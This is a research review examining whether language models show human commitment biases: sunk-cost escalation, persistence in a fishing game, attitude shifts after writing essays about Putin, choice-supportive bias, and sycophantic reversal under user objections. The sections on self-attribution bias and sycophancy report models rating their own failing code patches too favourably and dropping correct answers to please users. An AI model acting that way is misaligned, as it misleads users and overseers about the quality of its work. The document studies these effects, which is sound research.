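Bose tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk cost effect by asking it whether to continue various business projects, with or without a sentence about the money already invested. In people, mentioning the investment raises the rate of choosing to continue by about 35 percentage points. Bose tried twelve combinations of label, content and personality (warm and cooperative, sceptical and independent, or none), with 160 answers in each. The effect was exactly zero in nine combinations and at most 1.9 points in either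 direction in the other three.

gpt-oss-120B did not imitate the sunk-cost fallacy even when the prompt named it, which counts against the idea that models reproduce every human bias described in their training data. But the fallacy was easy to avoid in this test, because the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A bias as strong as the human one should still have appeared, since participants in Arkes and Blumer's radar scenario wanted to finish a plane that was clearly inferior to a rival's. The test could easily have missed a weaker bias.

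A more sensitive test would use projects that the model continues about half the time when the prompt doesn't mention past spending. If the model continued them 60% of the time after reading that the company had already spent $10m, the extra 10 percentage points would be a sunk-cost effect, provided the $10m carried no information about the project's prospects.

Bose's null result is compatible with the study of the desperate executive, because the personalities in Bose's prompts were one-sentence descriptions of temperament, and none gave the model a job, a reputation or money to lose. Bose tested only one model for sunk costs, but cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight others.

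### A game that rewards letting go

All the tests so far involve one or two decisions in a story. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, also used a longer game that psychologists had designed to study persistence in people. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each full net earns a point. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind empties it. The game lasts 300 rounds, and the quantity of each animal on offer changes from round to round.

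Suppose a net holds 33 animals and already contains 20 crabs. If the game keeps offering 2 crabs or 8 octopuses a round, filling the net with crabs will take seven more rounds. Starting again with octopuses will take only five, so the player should throw the crabs away. The crabs bring a full net closer, so they are not a sunk cost in the strict sense. The game measures whether players keep them for longer than this advantage justifies.

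The measure is an indifference point, the potential gain from switching at which a player is as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player's would be 0, and higher numbers mean too much persistence. Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 40 times.

| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
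| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

People persisted too long, and so did most of the models. GPT-5 was more persistent than people, so it filled fewer nets. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, switched too often instead.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched too rarely for the researchers to calculate an indifference point. It kept its first choice of animal throughout 30 of its 40 games and switched once in each of the other ten. The order of the list changed every round, so it was not just picking the first animal listed.

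Unlike the desperate executive, these models were dealing with the results of their own choices. But the game does not show why they persisted. Each new prompt listed every earlier round, so after a model had chosen crabs fifty times, its prompt contained fifty records of that choice. Copying alone could keep it choosing crabs, even if the contents of the net had no effect on its choices.

Another experiment by Molinaro and colleagues gives some support to the copying explanation. Players tried to discover recipes for potions and could change potion at any time. GPT-5.4, playing through the same web page as human participants, tended to choose the same potion and ingredients repeatedly, even after they had failed. Switching after a failed attempt in this game wastes nothing, so copying is a better explanation than reluctance to waste something. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played both this game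 and the fishing game, also tended to stay with one potion while usually failing to make it. It may still have persisted in the fishing game for another reason, because switching there would have emptied its net.

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people on both measures in the table, and when it switched, it nearly always picked the best alternative, as people did. This similarity may come from its training data, since the original human data were public and Molinaro and colleagues cannot rule out that Google trained the model on them.

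### Does it matter whose work it was?

If models become attached to their own decisions, they should be less likely to abandon their own failed work than someone else's. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models worked as agents that answered questions by searching a small collection of documents. All the people and events in the documents were fictional, so the agents could not answer from memory.

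Some documents led towards the answer and others towards a dead end. Before an agent began, Xiao and Yu filled its record with either ten steps of dead-end searching or neutral steps of the same form and length. The agent could then search or open a document 12 times in total. Xiao and Yu counted the agent as having changed strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly useful documents.

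After the neutral record, eight of the nine models tested this way changed strategy in every run. After the dead-end record, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 95% of runs and Opus 5 in 85%. The rate fell by 63.5 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and did not change for MiniMax M2.5. The smallest differences are uncertain because each comparison had at most 200 runs, so five points amount to ten runs or fewer. The neutral record was just as long as the dead-end record, so a long context alone does not explain the drop.

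Xiao and Yu then kept the earlier work the same and varied only whether they described it as the agent's own or someone else's. They detected no difference in any model. The largest gap, eight points in Qwen3-Next, ran opposite to the human pattern, with the agent changing strategy less often when told the work was someone else's.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to isolating ownership, which Staw thought was the most important condition in people, and ownership made no detectable difference. A record of failed work can hold an agent back even if the agent has no reason to defend it. The agent may treat the failed searches as examples to copy, or they may make that line of inquiry look more promising than it is.

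There are two reasons for caution. Xiao and Yu wrote the dead-end steps themselves, so the agents had not done the work even when the prompt said they had. An agent might respond differently to searches it had chosen. The failed steps also used none of the agent's 12 actions. The agent had therefore lost nothing, so the experiment tests attachment to past work better than it tests the dislike of waste.

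None of these studies shows a model putting more into a failing project because it had chosen that project. When o4-mini had made the choice itself, it gave the failing division slightly less than when it had not. The only large, clearly reported effect involving money came from a prompt that described a character, so role-play is the more likely cause, although Barkett and colleagues did not test it against the alternatives.

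A direct test would combine their first and fourth studies. The model would make the first investment itself in half the runs and inherit a failing one in the other half. Within each half, it would play either an executive with stock options and a reputation to protect or one with nothing to lose. All four versions would use the same figures for the two divisions. If the role causes the escalation, the model should favour the failing division whenever its character has something to lose, whoever made the first investment. If making the first investment causes it, the model should give the failing division more money when it made that investment itself than when it inherited it, even if its character has nothing to lose.

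## Do models shift their stated views to match what they wrote?

An assistant could escalate its commitment to a project without any attachment to the money or the original decision if arguing for the project raises the assistant's opinion of it, as writing a justification may have done for Staw's students. Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o show that writing an essay can strongly shift the opinions the model states afterwards. It is less clear that this resembles what happens in people.

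### The Putin essays

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted the induced-compliance experiment for a chatbot. Through the ChatGPT website, they asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin is a good leader or a bad one. They told the model it was free to choose a side, but that they had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. In a comparison group of conversations, they asked for an essay about the normal distribution in statistics.

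The researchers then introduced a task they described as unrelated. They told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay and asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin. It rated his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision on seven-point scales. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another.

The first study had 150 conversations, 50 for each kind of essay. Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into a score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score averaged 1.04 after essays in favor of Putin, −1.03 after essays against him and almost exactly 0 after essays about the normal distribution.

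The second study used 900 conversations to vary whether GPT-4o had a nominal choice. In half of them, the researchers told it that it "must" write a particular essay and added "I insist".

| Essay | Free to choose | Instructed |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| About the normal distribution | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Against Putin | −1.08 | −0.91 |
| Gap between for and against | 2.32 | 1.76 |
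| The same gap expressed as d | 4.18 | 3.23 |

The essay mattered much more than the choice, since about three-quarters of the gap was present when the model had no choice. Compared with the matching essays about the normal distribution, choice added 0.29 to the shift in favour of Putin and 0.27 to the shift against him.

Lehr and colleagues note that effects this large do not occur in research on people. That is true of d, but d is larger when ratings vary less, and repeated runs of one model vary much less than a group of people does. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), a news article about the research, reports that ratings after the two kinds of freely chosen essay differed by 1.5 points for Putin's leadership and 2 points for his effect on Russia. If each essay accounts for half of the gap, it moved the ratings by 13% to 17% of the scale. The students who argued for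 higher tuition fees in the 2024 replication moved by about 6% of the scale. GPT-4o therefore shifted two or three times as far as people did, a much smaller difference than the values of d suggest.

### From choice to a self

Lehr and colleagues had expected choice to make no difference. When it did, they concluded that GPT-4o had developed a "functional analog" of the human sense of self. Their argument has four steps:

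1. Text in the context pulls later text towards its tone, so an essay praising Putin could raise the ratings that follow.
2. This pull should be equally strong whether the model chose the essay or had to write it.
3. GPT-4o's ratings shifted more when it had a nominal choice.
4. So something else must contribute to the shift, and because choice only matters to someone who can regard an action as their own, the model must have something like a self.

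Lehr and colleagues do not claim that GPT-4o is conscious or has free will, and they think it most likely mimics human characteristics. When they published the research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they changed "cognitive consistency" in the title to "cognitive dissonance", although neither study had measured anything like discomfort.

### Carry-over of tone

There is good evidence that text in the context shifts the ratings towards its tone. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times, with the model writing the essay in some conversations and the user's message supplying it in others. They used the chat website, then direct access to the model through software, and finally a single block of text labelled as the work of either the user or the model.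 In every version, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay, even when the model had not written it.

So an essay can affect GPT-4o's stated views even if GPT-4o didn't write it. But the effects of reading and writing an essay may differ in size. In Janis and King's experiments with people, speakers changed their minds more than listeners did. Cummins and colleagues also did not vary choice, so their experiments do not explain the extra shift in the second study.

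They also object more broadly that everything a model does depends on its context, so the context cannot be a rival explanation to selfhood. This is correct, but it leaves open which part of the context matters. The context includes the tone of the essay, the label showing who wrote it and the sentence offering a choice, and an experiment can change each one separately.

*Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) rejects the charge that the original article treated GPT-4o as a person, since that article claimed only that the model mimics dissonance. It also presents new data that Lehr and colleagues say invalidate the critics' evidence.

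Carry-over of tone would matter for escalation even if no sense of self were involved. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a pitch for a project and then, in the same conversation, asks whether the project deserves more money. The pitch could make the answer more favorable, and asking the assistant to ignore it may not be enough, since GPT-4o's ratings followed its essays despite a similar instruction. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that stated beliefs also shift as context builds up, so writing a pitch is only one way this can happen.

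### The offer of a choice is also text

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that carry-over from the context should not depend on whether the model was given a choice. When GPT-4o rates Putin, the transcript still contains either "You can freely choose" or "I insist", and those words can affect the rating just as the rest of the transcript can.

Models could shift their stated views by making a sensible inference about what the writer believes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an essayist admires Putin. If essayists were asked for favourable essays but left free to choose, 80% of admirers would write one, and so would 30% of everyone else. A favourable essay would then raise the chance that its writer admires Putin to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If they were ordered to write one, 95% of admirers and 90% of the others would do so, and the chance would rise only to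 51%. A model that makes this inference and then continues as the same writer will therefore shift its stated views more after a free choice than after an order. This is close to Bem's self-perception theory. The model needs an idea of some writer to make the inference, but that writer need not be the model itself.

The choice wording might also have changed the essays, so Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. The favourable essays written with a free choice were slightly more positive about him than those written without one (6.41 against 6.28 on a seven-point scale). The critical essays were also slightly more positive with a free choice (1.14 against 1.04), which should have weakened the shift against him. Controlling for Claude's ratings reduced the extra effect of choice only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53.

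The check makes it unlikely that an obvious difference in essay quality explains the result, but it did not measure persuasiveness directly. In an early trial, Claude consistently refused to call favourable essays about Putin persuasive, so the researchers instead asked how well each essay would satisfy someone who already agreed with it, which an essay can do without being convincing.

A better test would swap the prompts before asking GPT-4o for its ratings. The essays it wrote under instruction would follow the offer of a choice, and the freely chosen essays would follow the instruction. Choice can affect the ratings only through the prompt's wording or the essay. If the extra shift appears with the offer of a choice, the model is responding to the wording. If it appears with the freely chosen essays, the offer changed the writing in a way that Claude's ratings missed.

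The early trials also suggest that wording matters. The first used slightly different prompts and did not tell the model to disregard the essay. In that trial, giving the model a choice lowered the leadership rating after a critical essay from 2.88 to 2.10, but did not raise the rating after a favourable essay (5.14 with a choice, 5.24 without). Of twelve early trials, most supported the effect of choice and a few did so less clearly.

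The effect is probably not a fluke of one large sample, however. Lehr and colleagues registered their plan for the second study before collecting its data, and according to Harvard's article, essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt confirmed the result. Changing the leader makes it less likely that the result depends on something specific to Putin. It does not rule out that the result depends on how the choice was worded, and testing that would require many paraphrases of both prompts.

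### Telling a model that a view is its own

Experiments on other models have separated ownership from tone more clearly, though they did not test free choice. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, such as whether breaking a promise is acceptable if it prevents serious harm. They recorded each model's answer on a seven-point scale, then presented the dilemma again with a different answer, which they said the model, the user or another AI had given earlier.

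GPT-4o came to favour the planted answer in 91% of trials when the prompt attributed it to the model itself, 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user, and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. The answer was the same in each case, so carry-over of tone can't explain these gaps. Cummins and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that models do not meaningfully distinguish their own text from the user's. The gaps were smaller in newer models.

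*Who Flips?* (2026) found an effect in the same direction when it presented seven models with arguments against their answers. Models changed their answers more often when told they had written the argument in an earlier session than when the same argument was presented anonymously. The difference averaged 7.1 percentage points, and all seven models showed an increase.

Both results can be explained without assuming that a model has a self that wants to be consistent. The models in Wang and Koch's experiment had never given the planted answers, and the effect came largely from the word "your". A model might reasonably treat "your previous answer" as the product of careful reasoning that is no longer available to it, or as a sign that the user expects the same answer again. Ownership had no detectable effect on Xiao and Yu's search agents, which answered factual questions, so an ownership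 label may matter more when there is no correct answer to find.

### Learning the expected result

GPT-4o might also have learned how people in dissonance experiments are supposed to behave. The prompt that offered it a choice used a typical instruction from this research, and published accounts usually report that choice increases attitude change.

In Harvard's article, Steven Lehr argues against this kind of explanation because dissonance is not known to be embedded in language the way biases about social groups are. But language contains plenty of evidence that choice affects how much a statement reveals about the speaker's views. Journalists treat a confession made under threat differently from a voluntary one, and readers know that an advertisement may not express the actor's opinion. A model could learn from such examples that forced statements reveal little, even without training on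 psychology textbooks.

The human evidence makes learned expectations a more plausible explanation. Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference to students in the multilab replication, but it made GPT-4o's ratings more favourable after essays for Putin (d = 0.98) and less favourable after essays against him (d = 0.25). If a model shows the textbook effect of choice more clearly than people do, it may have learned the effect from accounts of human behaviour instead of sharing the process supposed to cause it. This is an inference from comparing two different experiments, not a result of either. Bose found that naming a conformity experiment can produce its expected result in some models, but did not test dissonance.

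GPT-4o only partly matched the traditional theory, which predicts little attitude change when people write under orders. The model's ratings shifted a lot even then. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual compared with human research and may reflect a separate effect of the context. Carry-over and learned expectations would together produce a large shift whenever the model writes an essay and a somewhat larger one when it is offered a choice.

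Some evidence suggests that models don't automatically reproduce the results of famous experiments. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Google's small Gemma 2 model to simulate participants in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, with the payments raised to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. Some simulated participants followed a script based on a psychological theory, and others had no script. The table shows how enjoyable they rated the dull task, from −5 to +5.

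| Condition | Students in 1959 | Festinger script | Bem script | No script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment for praising the task | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Large payment for praising the task | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| No request to praise it | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

Without a script, Gemma 2 did not reproduce the famous difference between small and large payments. It rated the task 0.75 to 0.93 points higher after agreeing to praise it, whatever the payment, although Matyas and colleagues describe this version as showing no attitude change. The higher ratings are consistent with carry-over of tone. This result weakens the case for learned expectations but doesn't rule them out, because a small model like Gemma 2 may know less about psychology than GPT-4o.

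### Discomfort, inference or imitation?

The scripted participants produced the classic pattern under both the Festinger script and the Bem script, so matching human behaviour cannot identify its cause. Under the Festinger script, the model had to list the character's attitudes and beliefs, look for conflicts, note any discomfort and choose a way to relieve it. Under the Bem script, it had to answer only what kind of person the character was, what kind of situation this was and what such a person would do.

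They did so partly because the researchers kept adjusting the simulation until it worked. At first, many characters enjoyed turning pegs, treating it as meditation or a test of concentration, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious. The characters also helped the experimenter out of kindness, whatever the payment, until the researchers repeatedly emphasized the value of the money. The simulation shows that instructions based on either theory can produce the result, but it doesn't show which theory describes people or an ordinary chatbot.

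None of these experiments shows whether discomfort, self-perception, imitation or carry-over of tone explains GPT-4o's ratings. Self-perception would be the easiest to test. Researchers could show each transcript to a new copy of the model as a conversation between strangers, and ask what the writer really thinks of Putin. If choice affected the copy's guesses in the same way, ordinary inference about a writer could explain the result. If choice had no effect on the guesses, the model would be treating its own essay differently from a stranger's.

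Researchers could test whether GPT-4o is imitating dissonance experiments by offering a choice without their familiar language. For example, an agent could choose between two writing jobs on a task list, one of which pays slightly more into its budget. The effect of choice should weaken if GPT-4o had learned to recognise a standard experiment, but should remain if it was inferring the writer's views, as long as the choice was clear.

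Discomfort is the hardest to test. Telling a model about a pill like Zanna and Cooper's would only add another familiar story to its context, so researchers would have to suppress an internal state that appears when the model argues against its initial view. If the model's ratings still shifted just as much toward the essay's position, nothing like discomfort would be needed to explain the shift.

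## Why do models keep their own answers yet drop them when challenged?

GPT-4o's stated opinions shifted to match the essays it had written, yet chat models are also known for abandoning correct answers as soon as a user objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured both tendencies in the same experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025). Seeing its first answer made a model reluctant to change it, but the model still gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with it.

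### Showing a model its first answer

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. After the model chose, Kumaran and colleagues showed it advice from an invented adviser, described as another language model with a given accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They could make the adviser agree, disagree or give no opinion, and set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

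The transcript showed the model's first answer in half of the conditions and "xx" in the other half. The transcript was the model's only record of its choice, so replacing the answer with "xx" erased the choice from its memory, which no experimenter can do to a person. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

| Advice | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
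| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Agrees with the first answer | 0% | close to 0% |
| Disagrees with the first answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The 12%, calculated from the other figures in its column, reflects random variation rather than second thoughts. The model could not see its earlier answer, so it answered afresh each time. Because the software drew answers at random, the model sometimes gave a different one when it was unsure. When it could see its earlier answer, this variation disappeared and contrary advice had less than half the effect.

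Kumaran and colleagues also measured the model's confidence, using the probabilities it gave to the two options. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this a choice-supportive bias, which means being more confident in an option, or more reluctant to abandon it, because one chose it.

The extra confidence a model gains from seeing its own answer is a mistake, because the model could work out that answer again without being shown it. Ortega and colleagues described the same error in their prize-and-frog game. Kumaran and colleagues suggest something similar, that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence that produced it.

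People make a comparable mistake. Kumaran and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which participants watched a field of moving dots, made a two-way choice about their direction and then estimated the exact direction. The estimates were strongly biased towards the choice they had just made.

### Three simpler explanations

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was copying its first answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task easy enough for it to get right every time, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but its own right answer in only 8.8%, so it was reading the question. It may still have had a weaker tendency to copy, since it kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time, and copying could matter more when the right answer is less obvious.

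Another possibility was that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to facts learned in training. The first answer is in the transcript, but the latitude of a real city has to come from the model's parameters. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the answer and the facts were both in the context. Gemma still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% against 33.2%).

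Finally, the effect depended on whose answer Gemma was told it was seeing. It disappeared when the researchers left the answer visible but told Gemma that another model of similar size had given it. Gemma's final answer then differed from that answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma is biased towards an answer only if the answer is its own. However, the prompt varied more than the answer's source. It also listed the other model's accuracy as "unknown", which is a reason to ignore that model's answer, and included no such warning about Gemma's own. Even so, Gemma favoured the less informative answer. A similar model would probably be right about three-quarters of the time, so its answer would be evidence, whereas Gemma's own answer told it nothing new. A fairer test would give the same accuracy for both.

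### Too much weight on disagreement

Bayes' rule gives the right response to advice. If the model's confidence in its first answer is c, and an adviser who is right with probability q names the other option, its confidence should become:

c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q]

If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, the model's confidence should fall by 17 points, to 63%, and it should keep its answer. But when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, the model's confidence would fall by 43 points, to 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed moved confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

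By the same formula, the model's confidence in its answer drops below half only if c is less than q. It should therefore switch to the adviser's answer only when the adviser is more reliable than its own judgment, but Gemma switched much too readily.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if its confidence is below | Usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
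| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than a coin toss. Gemma still usually followed such an adviser unless it was at least 77% confident in its own answer.

These figures come from trials in which Gemma could not see its first answer, so the overreaction cannot depend on the model detecting that it has been challenged. Gemma must have given too much weight to an answer that conflicted with the one it would otherwise have favoured. The contrast with agreeing advice is partly arithmetical, because a model that is already 80% confident has little room to become more confident. But this does not fully explain the contrast. If agreeing advice had been exaggerated as much as opposing advice was in the example above, confidence would have risen about 1.6 times as far as it should have, not 1.095 times.

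When its answer was visible, Gemma still overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 2.0, even after the boost from seeing that answer was subtracted. The two effects can therefore occur together, and GPT-4o showed both strongly. It changed a visible answer in 0.7% of cases when it received no advice and in 83.8% when the adviser disagreed, almost as often as when the adviser disagreed and its answer was hidden (87.9%). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed a visible answer in only 36.2% of cases when the adviser disagreed.

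### Models that mark their own work

A latitude question gives a model little to examine. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also favour their own work when they can inspect all of it. Models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software bugs, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.

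Khullar and colleagues had the model rate its patch in the same reply that contained it, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. The AUROC was 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn, and 0.89 in the same reply.

AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. An equal rise for every patch would not have changed the ranking. The model was able to tell the two kinds of patch apart, since it did so almost perfectly in a new conversation. This illustrates self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate an action more favourably when it appears as the model's own than when it is presented as someone else's.

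Tsui (2025) found a larger gap in whether models correct mistakes at all. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer. For example, "The answer is 3" might follow the question "What is 1 + 1?" as part of the user's message, or as the start of the model's reply. The blind spot is:

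1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason before answering.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but did not do so without the prompt. One likely reason is that "The answer is 3" looks like the end of a reply, so the model will probably stop there. Adding "Wait" makes stopping less likely. When the error is in the user's message, the model still has to reply, which gives it an opportunity to correct the error. Every item in the benchmark contained an error, however, so this result does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a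 correct answer.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training, and the evidence is fairly strong. In five common collections of training examples, the typical reply contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. These findings support the conjecture that models persist partly because their training examples contain few false starts.

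Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, possibly because they didn't know enough to recognise the rest, whoever had made them. The 64.5% therefore does not mean that models could fix two-thirds of their everyday mistakes if they looked again.

### What makes text count as the model's own?

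Khullar and colleagues seem to contradict Kumaran and colleagues about the effect of telling a model who wrote an answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that telling Gemma its answer came from another model removed its bias toward that answer. But when Khullar and colleagues put a patch in the user's message and told the model that it had written the patch itself, its average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. The model was rating how risky the patch was, not whether it worked.

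The two results are compatible because the labeled text was in different turns. Gemma's answer stayed in the assistant's turn, where a model would normally treat text as its own, but it was labeled as not Gemma's. The patch was in the user's turn, where a model would normally treat text as somebody else's, and labeling it as the model's own was not enough to change that. So a label can cancel the bias that comes from the assistant's turn but cannot create the same bias elsewhere.

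| Study | Where the text appeared | Stated author | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Assistant's turn | The model | Strong bias |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Assistant's turn | Another model | No bias detected |
| Khullar and colleagues | Assistant's turn, with the model's own patch | None | Failing patches rated too highly |
| Khullar and colleagues | Assistant's turn, with another model's patch | None | Little or no bias in rating correctness |
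| Khullar and colleagues | User's turn | The model | Little or no bias |
| Tsui | Assistant's turn, with an inserted error | None | Far fewer corrections |

Labels do sometimes have a large effect. GPT-4o usually adopted a planted answer to a moral dilemma when Wang and Koch called it the model's own, perhaps because there was no correct answer to check. But the effect was strong only when the prompt combined the word "your" with "Note that". Newer models favoured the planted answer in 12% to 42% of trials when told it was their previous answer.

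The bias in rating code apparently requires the model to have written the patch, as well as the patch appearing in the model's own turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 that appeared in Claude's own turn, AUROC stayed at 0.99. The model need not recognise its work deliberately, since finding the text unsurprising may be enough.

Recognition cannot explain all the results either. Gemma's answers in the latitude experiment were single letters, which have no style to recognise, and the models in Tsui's experiment had not written the errors they failed to correct. In Tsui's experiment, however, an error in the assistant's turn was both attributed to the model and placed in the middle of a reply instead of before one, so either difference could have caused the blind spot.

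*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) varied the authorship and position of replies separately. Llama 3.1 70B read replies written by itself and four other models, with each reply placed in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside any chat format. The study measured the entropy of Llama's output, which is lower when the model is more certain. Entropy was lower for Llama's own text in every position, and lowest when that text was in the assistant's turn. The version of Llama without post-training did not distinguish its own text from that of other models.

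Post-training seems to create this sensitivity in stages. G. and Lindsey compared successive versions of another model, OLMo 3 32B. After training on example replies, the model was more certain when reading its own text, but only if that text was in the assistant's turn. After further training on pairs of better and worse replies, it was more certain wherever the text appeared.

Position and authorship therefore both affect how a model processes text. But entropy measures how sure a model is of the next word, not how highly it rates work, so these results do not prove that the same process causes self-attribution bias. The most plausible reading of all four studies is that position affects whether a model starts to check its work, and authorship affects how strictly it judges that work when asked to. Researchers could test this by asking models to rate their own and other models' patches,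 showing each patch once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's.

### Why models give in

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers usually attribute it to training on human preferences. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) summarises two influential studies. Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy increases with model size and with training on human feedback, and Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to people preferring replies that agree with them.

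Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can make a model much more likely to agree. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. A reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, will score that reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Fully optimised training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(0.20/β), where β controls how strongly training discourages the model from changing. If β is 0.1, the odds rise more than sevenfold, so a model that used to give each reply half the time would now agree 88% of the time.

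This could explain why models back down when a user merely expresses doubt. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" made models reverse their answers about 46% of the time and lowered their accuracy by 17% on average. Preference training explains Gemma's behaviour less well, because Gemma's advice came from another model, not the user, and Gemma overreacted only when that advice disagreed with its answer. Kumaran and colleagues therefore think that excessive sensitivity to contradiction is separate from sycophancy, though the same training may have encouraged it.

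An objection can tell a model that it is wrong and can also offer another answer. Tran tested these separately in small open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, on short factual questions. Asking the models again or agreeing with them fixed almost none of their wrong answers. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many, but supplying a plausible wrong answer also led the models to drop many correct ones. Saying "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative made correct answers less stable and rarely fixed wrong ones.

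Copying probably explains some of this. When Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 switched to the correct answer, they usually repeated the user's words exactly. A model that tends to adopt the last answer it read will look sycophantic even if it has not learned to please users.

Tran's results also show that a model can repeat a wrong answer for reasons other than commitment to it. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 wrong answers when Tran asked again. Starting a new chat fixed none of them, so the model had the same false belief whether or not its earlier answer was in the transcript. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%.

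Models differ widely in how often they change an answer after an objection that offers no alternative. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models on questions they could reliably answer. Such objections changed 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, slightly more than a stated wrong opinion did (32.8%), but only 0.8% of Gemma 2 9B's. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that sycophancy benchmarks usually fix the number of objections, their content and whether they name an answer. A model's score may therefore depend as much on these choices as on the model itself.

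### Holding a position for 25 turns

Newer models resist a single objection better than they resist a long argument. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who believes something false and never gives in. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. The simulated user adapted each message to the model's previous reply, for up to 25 turns. A model "collapsed" if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

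| Model | False claims: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

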